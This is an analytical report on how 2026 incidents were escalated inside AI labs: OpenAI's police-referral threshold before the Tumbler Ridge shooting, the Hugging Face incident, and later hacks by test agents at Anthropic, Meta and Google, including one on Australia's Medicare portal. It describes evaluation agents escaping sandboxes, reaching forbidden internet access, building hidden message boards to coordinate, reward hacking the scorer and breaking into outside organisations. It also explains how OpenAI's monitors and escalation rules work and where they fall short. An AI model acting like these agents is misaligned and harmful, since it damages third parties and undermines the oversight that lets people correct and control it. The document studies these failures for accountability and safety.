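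The clearest rule for blocking a model because of its behaviour came in 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new "blocking alignment evaluations" that take place before staff can use Astra models widely as coding agents. A model's behaviour can therefore delay its use, at least inside the company. But OpenAI introduced the rule to control powerful agents, and the rule relies on formal evaluations, so it does not fulfil the promise to act on qualitative signals.

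Lawsuits have so far revealed little about whether OpenAI kept its promises. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but HH was in use for only a few days and cannot account for most of them. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Officials had said in internal meetings that its potential for harm was difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) reports that by June OpenAI faced at least 18 related lawsuits in a coordinated California proceeding. Eight states sued separately on 14 October, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, a claim that no court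 has yet established, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

State investigators may eventually obtain what the testers wrote. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and demanded more rigorous testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of the same size subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could include the Slack channel and anything the testers sent to the people who approved HH.

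## The ChatGPT account flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting: how a threshold decided what was passed on

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Most of the victims were at the local secondary school. Ten days later, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reported that the company had considered telling the police at the time but decided that her activity did not meet its threshold for doing so.

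When OpenAI employees discussed this account in June 2025, some wanted to alert the police, but the company had a rule about when to do so, which gave their superiors a reason to refuse. Two months earlier, OpenAI's testers had no comparable rule for deciding when their unease about a model should delay a release.

### From the automatic flag to the ban

The Wall Street Journal first reported the debate inside OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the user described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT over several days, and an automated system flagged the chats. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the account then went to human reviewers (O’Leary, 2026). They had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the case warranted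 referral to law enforcement.

About a dozen employees discussed the referral. The Standard reported that some of them saw the chats as a sign of real-world violence and urged leaders to alert the authorities. These reports do not give the number who held that view.

| Step | Who held the decision | Result | What is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Nobody; software applied limits that OpenAI had set | The account went to human review | OpenAI's letter |
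| Human review | Reviewers | They examined the rule violation and a possible referral | OpenAI's letter |
| Internal discussion | About a dozen staff, who could apparently recommend but not decide | Some urged a report to the police | The Journal's reporting; OpenAI confirms that it considered a referral |
| Decision on the referral | Company leaders, whom the reports do not name | No referral | OpenAI confirms the result, the Journal reported who decided |
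| Ban | OpenAI has not said which role | OpenAI closed the account | OpenAI's letter |

OpenAI had earlier said, in Gizmodo's summary, that a human reviewer who judged someone to be an imminent threat to others could report that person to the police. In this case, the decision about whether to report went to people above the reviewers, and who made it is now in dispute.

Thirty people who were present at the shooting sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in September 2026. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegations that the Intelligence and Investigations team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Canada's national police force, and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning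 that the plaintiffs think it is true but cannot yet prove it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part, and denied that public relations played any role. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, but in the statement Bond quotes he did not say who made the decision in June 2025. The threshold may have been little more than a justification if the plaintiffs are right, but its wording probably mattered a great deal if Kwon is.

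### What each word required

The threshold was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". A shooting is serious physical harm, and "to others" excludes users who threaten only themselves. "Credible" and "imminent" are harder to judge, and a case has to meet both conditions. "Credible" concerns whether the person means it and could do it, and "imminent" concerns how soon it could happen.

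O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had since made its criteria "more flexible" because a user may not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence. This suggests that reviewers applying these words in June 2025 had counted the absence of such details heavily against a referral. She also wrote that OpenAI had not found "credible and imminent planning", which is a narrower test than risk, since someone can be dangerous without telling a chatbot where and when they will act.

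Suppose two reviewers read the same chats and both think the user may one day shoot someone. The first notes that the user has returned to the subject for days, and would call the police because nobody can rule out an attack next week. The second looks for a place, a weapon and a date, and finds no date. The second reviewer can correctly say that the case does not meet the threshold, even though both agree about the danger.

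Another case shows how much depends on the interpretation of "credible". A Texas teenager role-played a shooting at his own school with ChatGPT and uploaded photos of himself with a gun and a map of the building, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a later Journal report. He had identified a target and apparently had the means, but he had asked the chatbot to "fantasize". OpenAI's leaders did not report him, and employees know of no violence he has committed since. The company did report a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting.

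The attack in Tumbler Ridge came eight months after the ban. US prosecutors, who charged an alleged accomplice in October 2026, say the attacker and the accomplice discussed preparations from November 2025. OpenAI may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. In that case, the leaders who decided against a referral applied the rule correctly, and the fault lay in the rule, which could not deal with a danger that developed over months.

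Outsiders cannot check this because they have only other people's descriptions of what the user wrote. The Journal's word "scenarios" could refer to fiction. According to one of the April lawsuits, OpenAI's systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", which may be only the name of a category. The Government of British Columbia (2026) refers to "explicit, flagged threats". According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, OpenAI had not shown the chats to the public or the Canadian government when it wrote to the minister in February.

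The lawsuits also differ on what the employees called the danger. Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) describes a claim, filed in British Columbia in March, that moderators saw an imminent risk of serious harm. The plaintiffs in September allege that the investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people". Only the original messages would show whether employees used the words "imminent" and "credible", because OpenAI had published its threshold in February and the plaintiffs' lawyers may have taken the words from it. If employees did use both, they thought the case met the threshold, and their leaders disagreed with them about the facts.

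### How readily should a company call the police?

A reviewer usually knows little about a user beyond her chats, while the police may know much more. The police had dealt with the attacker before over her mental health, as Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* noted, so they could have compared a tip in June 2025 with their own records. This is a good argument for a low threshold, though nobody has shown that a tip would have prevented the attack.

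A ban is also a poor substitute for a referral, because it removes access to the chatbot without making the person any less dangerous. This user opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

The argument for a high threshold is that mistaken reports cause harm. OpenAI told CityNews that unannounced police visits to people's homes can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, warned in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) that any reporting system will accuse innocent people. He said companies that automatically reported child abuse images had also reported parents who photographed their child in the bath.

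Choosing a threshold is harder because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and some of them write thrillers or act out violent fantasies that they will never carry out. Suppose reviewers find 1,000 users a year whose chats look like this user's, and two of them will later attack somebody. If OpenAI refers them all, police will investigate 998 people who were never going to attack anyone. If it refers only those who mention a date, it may miss both attackers.

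The South Korean lawyer Jung (2026) points out in the column *AI & Law* that under his country's law, a company could face a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy dispute if it reports. He also notes that a company that screens conversations for danger may bear more responsibility than one that never does. Courts that impose liability carelessly could therefore discourage companies from screening conversations.

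In the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met to settle the criteria for referring users to the police, and went through about ten cases, Mint reports. The investigators wanted to notify the police far more often than the roughly 15 to 30 times a year that was then typical. The legal team, reportedly echoing Altman's views, argued for more privacy. Mint does not say whether the Tumbler Ridge account was among the ten.

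The threshold mattered so much partly because OpenAI seems to have had few options between closing an account and calling the police. It has since added one for teenagers. If a family has linked its accounts, OpenAI may alert the parents when it detects signs of acute distress. This might have applied to this user, who was 17 in June 2025, but OpenAI designed the feature for distress rather than for threats to other people.

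### The same words, a different answer

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police if it discovered it today. Yet the published threshold has barely changed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), from April, still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI has instead changed the evidence that reviewers need. They can now refer a user who has not mentioned a target, means or timing, and mental health and behavioural experts help them with difficult cases. A reader who compared only the two published thresholds would probably not realise that they lead to opposite decisions about the same chats.

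OpenAI began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" before O'Leary's letter of 26 February, so probably before the attack. If the looser criteria were already in force by then, OpenAI apparently did not apply them to this older case. According to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026), Evan Solomon, the AI minister, soon told Altman he wanted OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP.

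OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds that trigger its automatic flags. Solomon replied that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan". The Logic reported that Sean Fraser, the justice minister, had already said the government would make changes itself if OpenAI did not do so very quickly.

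Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. In September, the provincial government said that the company's commitments had "yet to be matched by meaningful action for the people most affected", and then sued OpenAI. Jung writes that British Columbia wants compensation for its public costs and a court order changing how OpenAI handles violent conversations. OpenAI set this threshold itself, whereas legislators set the thresholds for reporting incidents under California's frontier AI law. A court could therefore find that OpenAI failed in its legal duty even if it followed its own rule.

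The first figures came on 30 October 2026, when OpenAI said it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter. That rate is more than 25 times the old one if the Journal's estimate of 15 to 30 a year is right and both figures count the same kind of case, but both conditions are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the third-quarter figure is the company's own and comes without a breakdown, so it may include referrals unrelated to planned violence.

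In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was working on stricter limits for users it believes are under 18. These would restrict information that could be misused, even if a user's chats show no violent intent. Reviewers would not have to make the judgement that divided them in June 2025, but the limits would also affect many harmless teenagers.

OpenAI will begin publishing regular reports in early 2027, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The number of referrals alone will not show whether the new threshold is better. To judge that, OpenAI would have to find out from the police how many of the people it reported turned out to be dangerous, and check how many dangerous users it decided not to report.

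## The Hugging Face incident, 2026: one team saw the signs and the incident leaders did not know

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. They were trying to improve their scores, and nobody had told them to attack another company. About six weeks earlier, a team at OpenAI had seen two warning signs. An agent was using a shared server to exchange messages with other agents, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and there were cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. When that server failed in early July, the people who led the response did not know about the messages.

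Almost all the public information about who knew what comes from OpenAI, mainly from the technical report and the blog post it published on 26 August.

### From the first sighting to the discovery

The table puts the four questions to each point in OpenAI's technical report. "Not stated" means that the report gives no answer.

| Date | Who noticed? | What did they call it? | Whom did it reach? | Who decided? |
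|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An unnamed internal team | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool, then responders | Not stated in the original words | On-call response staff | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop; the report names nobody with the final say |
| 5–7 July | A monitoring system, after the server failed | A security incident | Leaders responsible for detection and response | Not stated; the tests resumed on 7 July |
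| 16–17 July | Hugging Face | A security incident | OpenAI, which enquired as a customer | Not stated |
| 19–20 July | A security monitoring tool, then responders | At first, unusual account activity | Hugging Face and OpenAI's executives | Responders began stopping the tests; the report names no individual |

The agents' first message was on 12 May, when one asked the others for a missing file. The team made its observation around 26 May, which the technical report describes in one sentence. The report's closing list of key events times the agents' actions to the minute, but it omits the May observation and the June alert, and the first human action it includes is from 5 July. The omissions may be because the list covers only "technical" events, but readers still learn far more about what the agents did than about what the staff did.

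The alert of 27 June came from a monitoring tool that had picked up unusual traffic inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the traffic to a cybersecurity evaluation and its message board, but apparently missed that the agents had gained administrator rights over the server the evening before the alert. OpenAI writes that responders found evidence of such a compromise on 5 July.

This mistake is easy to make in a cybersecurity evaluation because the agents are supposed to attack things. Once the responders knew that the traffic came from the evaluation, it had an ordinary explanation. NASA staff who had seen foam fall on earlier flights were in a similar position. But each agent had a particular target, and cooperating or roaming the network was not part of the task, so knowing that the traffic came from the evaluation did not settle whether the evaluation allowed it.

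The server failed late on 4 July because the agents were using it so heavily. This time responders acted quickly. They found an administrator account that nobody had authorised, opened a security incident and took the server offline on 5 July. They had a rebuilt server running within hours and told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. OpenAI had therefore given the agents' behaviour its full attention only after a service broke, the kind of failure that ordinary software monitoring catches best.

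According to OpenAI's blog post, rebuilding the server also wiped the old message board as a side effect. The responders had preserved the old server's storage, so someone who knew about the board could presumably still have read it.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert about its research network. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later, still without any sign of a link to Hugging Face. They found the link on 20 July, when Hugging Face credentials turned up among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials, and said the name of OpenAI's server had appeared in its own investigation.

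The technical report does not say when Hugging Face noticed that name. If Hugging Face had noticed it by 17 July, and if OpenAI's enquiry had reached the investigators and not just a customer support desk, the two companies might have made the connection three days sooner. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but an earlier discovery might have prevented the agents from gaining control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July.

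### What the leaders did not know

OpenAI's central statement about the failure is that, on 5 and 6 July, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. If those leaders did not know the message board existed, the May observation had not reached them in any usable form, and plainer wording in a message they never received would not have helped.

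The statement is harder to reconcile with what happened on 27 June. Responders had found the message board by then, eight days before the leaders needed to know about it. The information had to get from the staff who handled one alert to the leaders who handled the next, not from a research team to a security team, and the staff and leaders probably worked in the same part of the company. Perhaps the on-call staff closed the alert once they had found its source, so nobody had a reason to look at it again. They may also have recorded only that an evaluation had caused the traffic. OpenAI's investigators may have chosen the phrase "improvised message board" in August.

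OpenAI's statement does not cover the internet access that the team also saw in May. The blog post says that people did not yet understand the broader implications of the message board and the internet access, but does not specify which people. The two documents also differ on how far OpenAI blames itself. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post, published the same day, says that they "should have".

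A full account would need to include which team saw the signs in May, whether it told anyone and in what words, whom the on-call staff advised in June, and who approved the restart on 7 July. The team's identity matters because alignment researchers, the people running the training and the engineers who maintained the server would each have described the behaviour differently and known different people to tell. OpenAI said in August that it was separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents during training and evaluation.

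Jargon is therefore an inferred cause of the failure, and other explanations are possible. The team may have told nobody outside its own group, or somebody may have understood the report and thought it unimportant. Commercial pressure is another possible cause, given how executives answered the two employees who e-mailed them about security, but nothing published connects that exchange with the decision of 27 June. Timing may also have contributed, because 27 June was a Saturday, the alerts of 5 and 19 July came on Sundays, and specialists are harder to reach at weekends.

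### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident, two from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and had access to about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by both organisations, estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board that began on 8 July. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

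The investigators did not examine how the staff had responded. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned reforms and the earlier events in training. Their review period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out or try to confirm its claims. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says any omission important to its conclusions is marked. The report is good evidence about the agents, but it cannot confirm what OpenAI's leaders knew on 5 July.

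METR also discloses a conflict relevant to outside reporting in general. It knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and it says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction choices. It still stands by its conclusions.

Nobody read the agents' transcripts from 8 to 13 July in time because OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. One agent that found the message board wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and OpenAI quotes another that declined to join in because the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking". An executive could have understood either sentence, so jargon was not the obstacle on those days. Word choice could have mattered only in May, June and the first days of July, when people had seen something and had to tell others about it.

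### Between security and alignment

OpenAI's explanation is that agents can behave in new ways that do not fit its safety or security categories. This explanation is persuasive for the message board. The agents built the first one with a login that OpenAI had given them, so a security engineer looking for a break-in would not have found one. No customer was harmed, so a product safety team had little to investigate. Messages between agents are not suspicious in themselves, because OpenAI trains some models to work together through an official tool. To see the problem, someone had to know that these agents were meant to work alone and ask why they had stopped doing so.

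The explanation is weaker for the internet access. The agents got access that OpenAI had forbidden, which is a breach of a security policy by most definitions, including the one NIST lists, so the May team didn't need a new category for it.

The security label also influenced OpenAI's response on 5 July. It led to a quick and competent repair of the server, but the repair could not undo what the model had learned. According to OpenAI, the agents that created the new message board on 8 July had gone through training while the old board and the route to the internet were open. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. An alignment researcher involved in the response might have asked whether the agents would find another way to communicate, and that concern would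 have been a good reason not to resume the tests two days later.

The May observation may have been the most valuable of the three early chances to intervene. Acting on it in late May might have stopped OpenAI from training a model for weeks under conditions that rewarded the behaviour, whereas stopping the test on 27 June would have interrupted some agents.

OpenAI continued to treat the incident as a security matter for some time. OpenAI (2026) filed its first public announcement, on 21 July, under "Security" and called the event a "security incident during model evaluation". By then the concern had reached the board's Safety and Security Committee, which was overseeing the review. OpenAI later acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and had since come to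 see misalignment as the cause. This describes how OpenAI thought about the attack after discovering it, so it makes a similar view on 5 July more likely but does not prove it.

Even the August reports describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Both are reward hacking, but an evaluator told that agents are looking for the answers will hide the answers better, while one told that they are trying to fool the scorer should also question which earlier scores were genuine.

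### The June alert in three wordings

The following messages are invented. Each describes, accurately but incompletely, roughly what OpenAI's responders found on 27 June.

A security engineer might have written, "Unusual internal traffic traced to a scheduled cyber evaluation. No outside attacker, no customer systems affected." The natural reply would be "Thanks, closing this," because the engineer wanted to know whether an intruder had got in, and none had. At most, somebody would tighten a network setting or silence the alert for this test.

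An evaluator would focus on the results and write, "Agents in the cyber evaluation are sharing hints through the package server, so scores from this run may be too high." Colleagues will discuss whether they can still use the scores and may schedule a cleaner run for the following week. They may also let the current run finish, since the computing time is already paid for.

An alignment researcher might have said, "Agents we meant to keep apart have found a way to communicate, and they are helping each other get round our restrictions. If we close this route, the model may look for another." This wording gives responders reason to consider whether to stop and to check what the same model has done elsewhere. But a responder who has never worked on alignment may find the prediction far-fetched.

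A fourth version could avoid specialist language: "Test agents are sending each other messages, which the test was designed to prevent. We don't know how many are involved or what else they have reached. I would stop the test until we do. Who can decide that today?" Here the writer says which rule was broken, admits what they don't know, proposes an action and asks who has the authority to take it. Someone might still have chosen to continue the test, but they would have been making a decision about the agents rather than about an alert.

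The responders did not know how the incident would end, which made the right message harder to write. The most alarming fact was that another team had seen the same kind of behaviour a month earlier, in May. Without knowing that, the responders could not have written "this is the second time", however carefully they chose their words. A searchable record of odd behaviour, open to both security and alignment staff, might have helped more than a better vocabulary.

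### The new escalation protocol

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan in July. In August, it announced that it would add a misalignment protocol with four main parts.

The protocol will list types of behaviour that staff must escalate, and give each a severity level and a response. The examples include getting past another company's security, as well as the two triggers already mentioned, getting round a boundary and unauthorised coordination. Both signs from May would qualify, so a team that saw them under the protocol could point to an item on the list without having to persuade anyone that the behaviour was dangerous. The Tumbler Ridge case suggests that people will still argue about how to apply the list, because somebody must decide whether a particular exchange between agents counts as "unauthorized".

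OpenAI also promised to specify which teams must take part in a response. This promise addresses the problem of 5 July most directly, provided that those teams include alignment researchers. OpenAI also promised to clarify who can make which decisions, including whether to isolate a system and whether to tell other affected companies. The protocol will build on OpenAI's existing procedures for passing on what monitors or employees find.

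Two time limits apply to alerts from the chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying. For the most severe alerts, responders then have another 30 minutes, as described earlier, to rule out a false positive, so the pause should come within an hour of the monitor's finding. On 19 July, the first attempts to stop the evaluation came more than five hours after the alert. OpenAI is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

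The term "false positive" could cause the same kind of trouble as "in-family" and "imminent". It can mean that the monitor was wrong about what happened, or that it was right but the event was harmless. The 27 June alert was correct, since the traffic was real and came from agents using the network in ways nobody had planned. But a responder who traced it to an evaluation might well have called it a false positive and let the test continue. The rule would be safer if it required staff to show that the behaviour was permitted.

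The rule about pausing would not have applied in May, because people, not a monitor, made the observation. In September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues. On the same day, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and publish such cases. Together, the process and the framework might have given the May team somewhere to send its observation and other teams somewhere to find it.

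### The cost of false alarms

A rule to pause when in doubt will sometimes stop harmless work. Suppose the monitors send 40 severe alerts in a month, of which two are real. If responders can dismiss 30 of the 38 false ones within half an hour, they will pause eight harmless runs to catch two dangerous ones. The harmless runs lose little time if each pause lasts an afternoon, but much more if approval for a restart takes a week. The delay depends heavily on who may approve a restart and how quickly, which is one reason decision rights matter as much as the time limit.

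People may also adapt to the rule. A responder who knows that doubt will halt a colleague's expensive experiment has a reason to resolve the doubt quickly. After enough false alarms, people could start using the half hour to find an excuse to continue.

OpenAI has tried to limit the problem by filtering alerts before they reach a person. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four layers of automatic checks. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first layer runs quick tests of a model's internal activity, which OpenAI has set to catch as much as possible even if that produces false alarms. A second model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent can go through the whole history. For sensitive work, a fourth check compares the transcript with network records before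 anyone receives an alert. The most important training runs skip the first layer.

This design should spare responders many pointless pages, but it again separates security from alignment. OpenAI uses one investigating agent to look for security cases that need intervention, such as a sandbox escape, and another to look for behaviour that alignment researchers may want to study. A few agents leaving each other notes on a server could easily seem like something to study. If such a case goes only to the second investigator, it might end up in a research queue without security responders hearing about it, which may be what happened in May.

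### The September pause

The new arrangements were tested in September, when a model exploited a configuration error during a training run and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language article *OpenAI*.

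In June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to test agents and let the test continue. Three months later, a comparable sign led to a pause that extended far beyond the run that produced it. The change is encouraging, but it does not show that the protocol caused it. OpenAI had just been through a public scandal, and almost anyone at the company would have taken an escape seriously by then, even without a written rule. The case was also easy to identify, because a model that reaches the internet from a closed environment has plainly gone beyond its limits. Behaviour as ambiguous as the first notes on the message board would be a harder test.

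OpenAI also replayed the recorded events of July with its current monitors switched on. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had also said in August that it used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this type of behaviour, so they may do worse on a new incident than they did in the replay.

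The replay shows how quickly a machine can produce a warning, but not what people would have done with it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff had a correct alert and had found its source. A pause would have depended on how they judged what they found. The rule on false positives could make the biggest difference to that judgment, if responders apply it strictly.

Some critics doubt that rules will be enough. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in the autumn. Robinson agreed with other former employees that AI companies are not careful enough, but argued that fixing this requires a change in the companies' culture, beyond specific rules or new laws. thezvi adds that people determined to get round a rule will always find a way. Nothing published suggests that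 anyone at OpenAI was trying to get round a rule on 27 June. The on-call staff seem to have made an ordinary judgement under the procedures they had, so a clearer procedure is a reasonable remedy. Robinson's criticism applies better to what happens when a pause becomes costly and the people who want to continue outrank the responder.

By November, OpenAI was willing to accept some delay. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions pauses in internal training and the decision to hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and admits that the new requirements slow releases. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. The post says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions but doesn't specify when it must.

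## Test incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google and the Australian Medicare portal: who was told, and when

Two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three in which its Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In each case, the people who discovered the incident worked for a different organisation from those who most needed to know about it.

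The Medicare incident is the best documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of government e-mails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Most of the dates for the other incidents come from the companies themselves, including those in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

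| Incident | Date of the event | When the developer learned of it, and from whom | When the affected party heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April 2026 | 23–24 July, from its own review | 27 July for two organisations; the third by September | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August, from its own review | By September | September |
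| Meta | No date given | Late July, from Irregular, its testing contractor | No date given | 5 August |
| Google | May 2026 | Late July, from Irregular | No date given, though Google says all three companies know | About 18 September |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August, from its own review | 10 September | By 24 September, from the prime minister |

### Slow to find out, or slow to tell

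Nearly all of Anthropic's delay came before it detected the incidents. It found the first three up to almost four months after they happened. Three days after finding them, it told the organisations it could reach, and it published its account three days after that. The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic explained in September that its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. Faster escalation would have made little difference, because nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about any of the incidents until late July.

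OpenAI was slow both to find the Medicare incident and to report it. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the agent entered the portal. The company e-mailed the Australian government 29 days later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after that. The delay in finding the incident is understandable, since it turned up in a review of billions of test and training runs that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face attack. It is harder to excuse the 29 days OpenAI took to tell the government, because the company already had a written record of what its agent had done.

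Google's delay was mostly a decision not to publish. It learned of its incidents at the end of July and felt that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google's reasons, according to Senjo M R's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), were that the hacks had done no damage and were comparable to a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation invites outsiders to look for holes in its systems and pays those who find them. The comparison is weak because nothing suggests that these companies had invited Gemini.

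Google said it had made sure the three companies knew and had notified the authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. If so, the people who could repair the damage or investigate it did not depend on publication to learn of it. But other developers also learn from publication what to look for in their own tests. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published. Three other developers had disclosed the same kind of fault before Google did, so Google's silence probably hid little from other developers. The silence did leave legislators and the public with too low a count of incidents during a summer when they were debating how serious the problem was.

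Meta's case is the hardest to judge. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta confirmed the incident after The Information, a technology news site, had broken the story, so outsiders cannot tell how long Meta would otherwise have waited. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Outsiders also don't know when the incident happened or when the hacked company learned of it, so they cannot tell whether any delay was in detection or escalation.

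### When a contractor runs the test

The security company Irregular built or ran the tests behind the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents, and OpenAI also used it. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post from early August in which OpenAI described an attack on a real website during an Irregular test. Irregular said in September that the breaches were all part of one issue, which it had disclosed to the developers in late July.

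Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until Anthropic's own review, and that it told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular probably then checked the tests it had run for other clients and warned them. The dates fit, but nobody has published that sequence of events. If it is right, Google heard about its own model's hacks because OpenAI had announced a different incident, which led Anthropic to look for similar ones and alert Irregular, a contractor the companies happened to share. Each developer could see only its own tests, so Irregular was in the best position to notice that the same fault affected several of them.

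Using a contractor adds a second organisation with its own incident process. Suppose an engineer at a testing company discovers that a client's model was in a real firm's database overnight. Her company's procedure covers intrusions into its own network, and there has been none. The client's procedure starts only when somebody at the client reports an incident, and her contact there is the manager who ordered the test and is waiting for the scores. The contract requires her company to report "security incidents", but defines them as leaks of the client's confidential information, and none has leaked.

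The contract may also fail to specify who should call the hacked firm. The testing company left open the connection that the developer's model went through, so each could reasonably expect the other to call. Each may also worry that calling would look like an admission of fault. Confidentiality can make this worse if the testing company is not allowed to tell one client what happened to another.

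Nothing published shows what Irregular's contracts required. Anthropic notified the affected organisations itself. Google said, "We ensured the three entities were made aware", without specifying whether Google or Irregular told them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models, publicly reported an incident from its own test of a Claude model on 4 August. A public institute can report incidents publicly more easily than a company whose customers are the developers.

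### The e-mail about a "security vulnerability"

OpenAI ran the Medicare agent itself, so no contractor had to relay the discovery. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, its security team emailed Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the message during a daily inbox check at 2.12 p.m. on Friday 11 September and began to validate the report the following Monday. The matter began to move up through the government only after they confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

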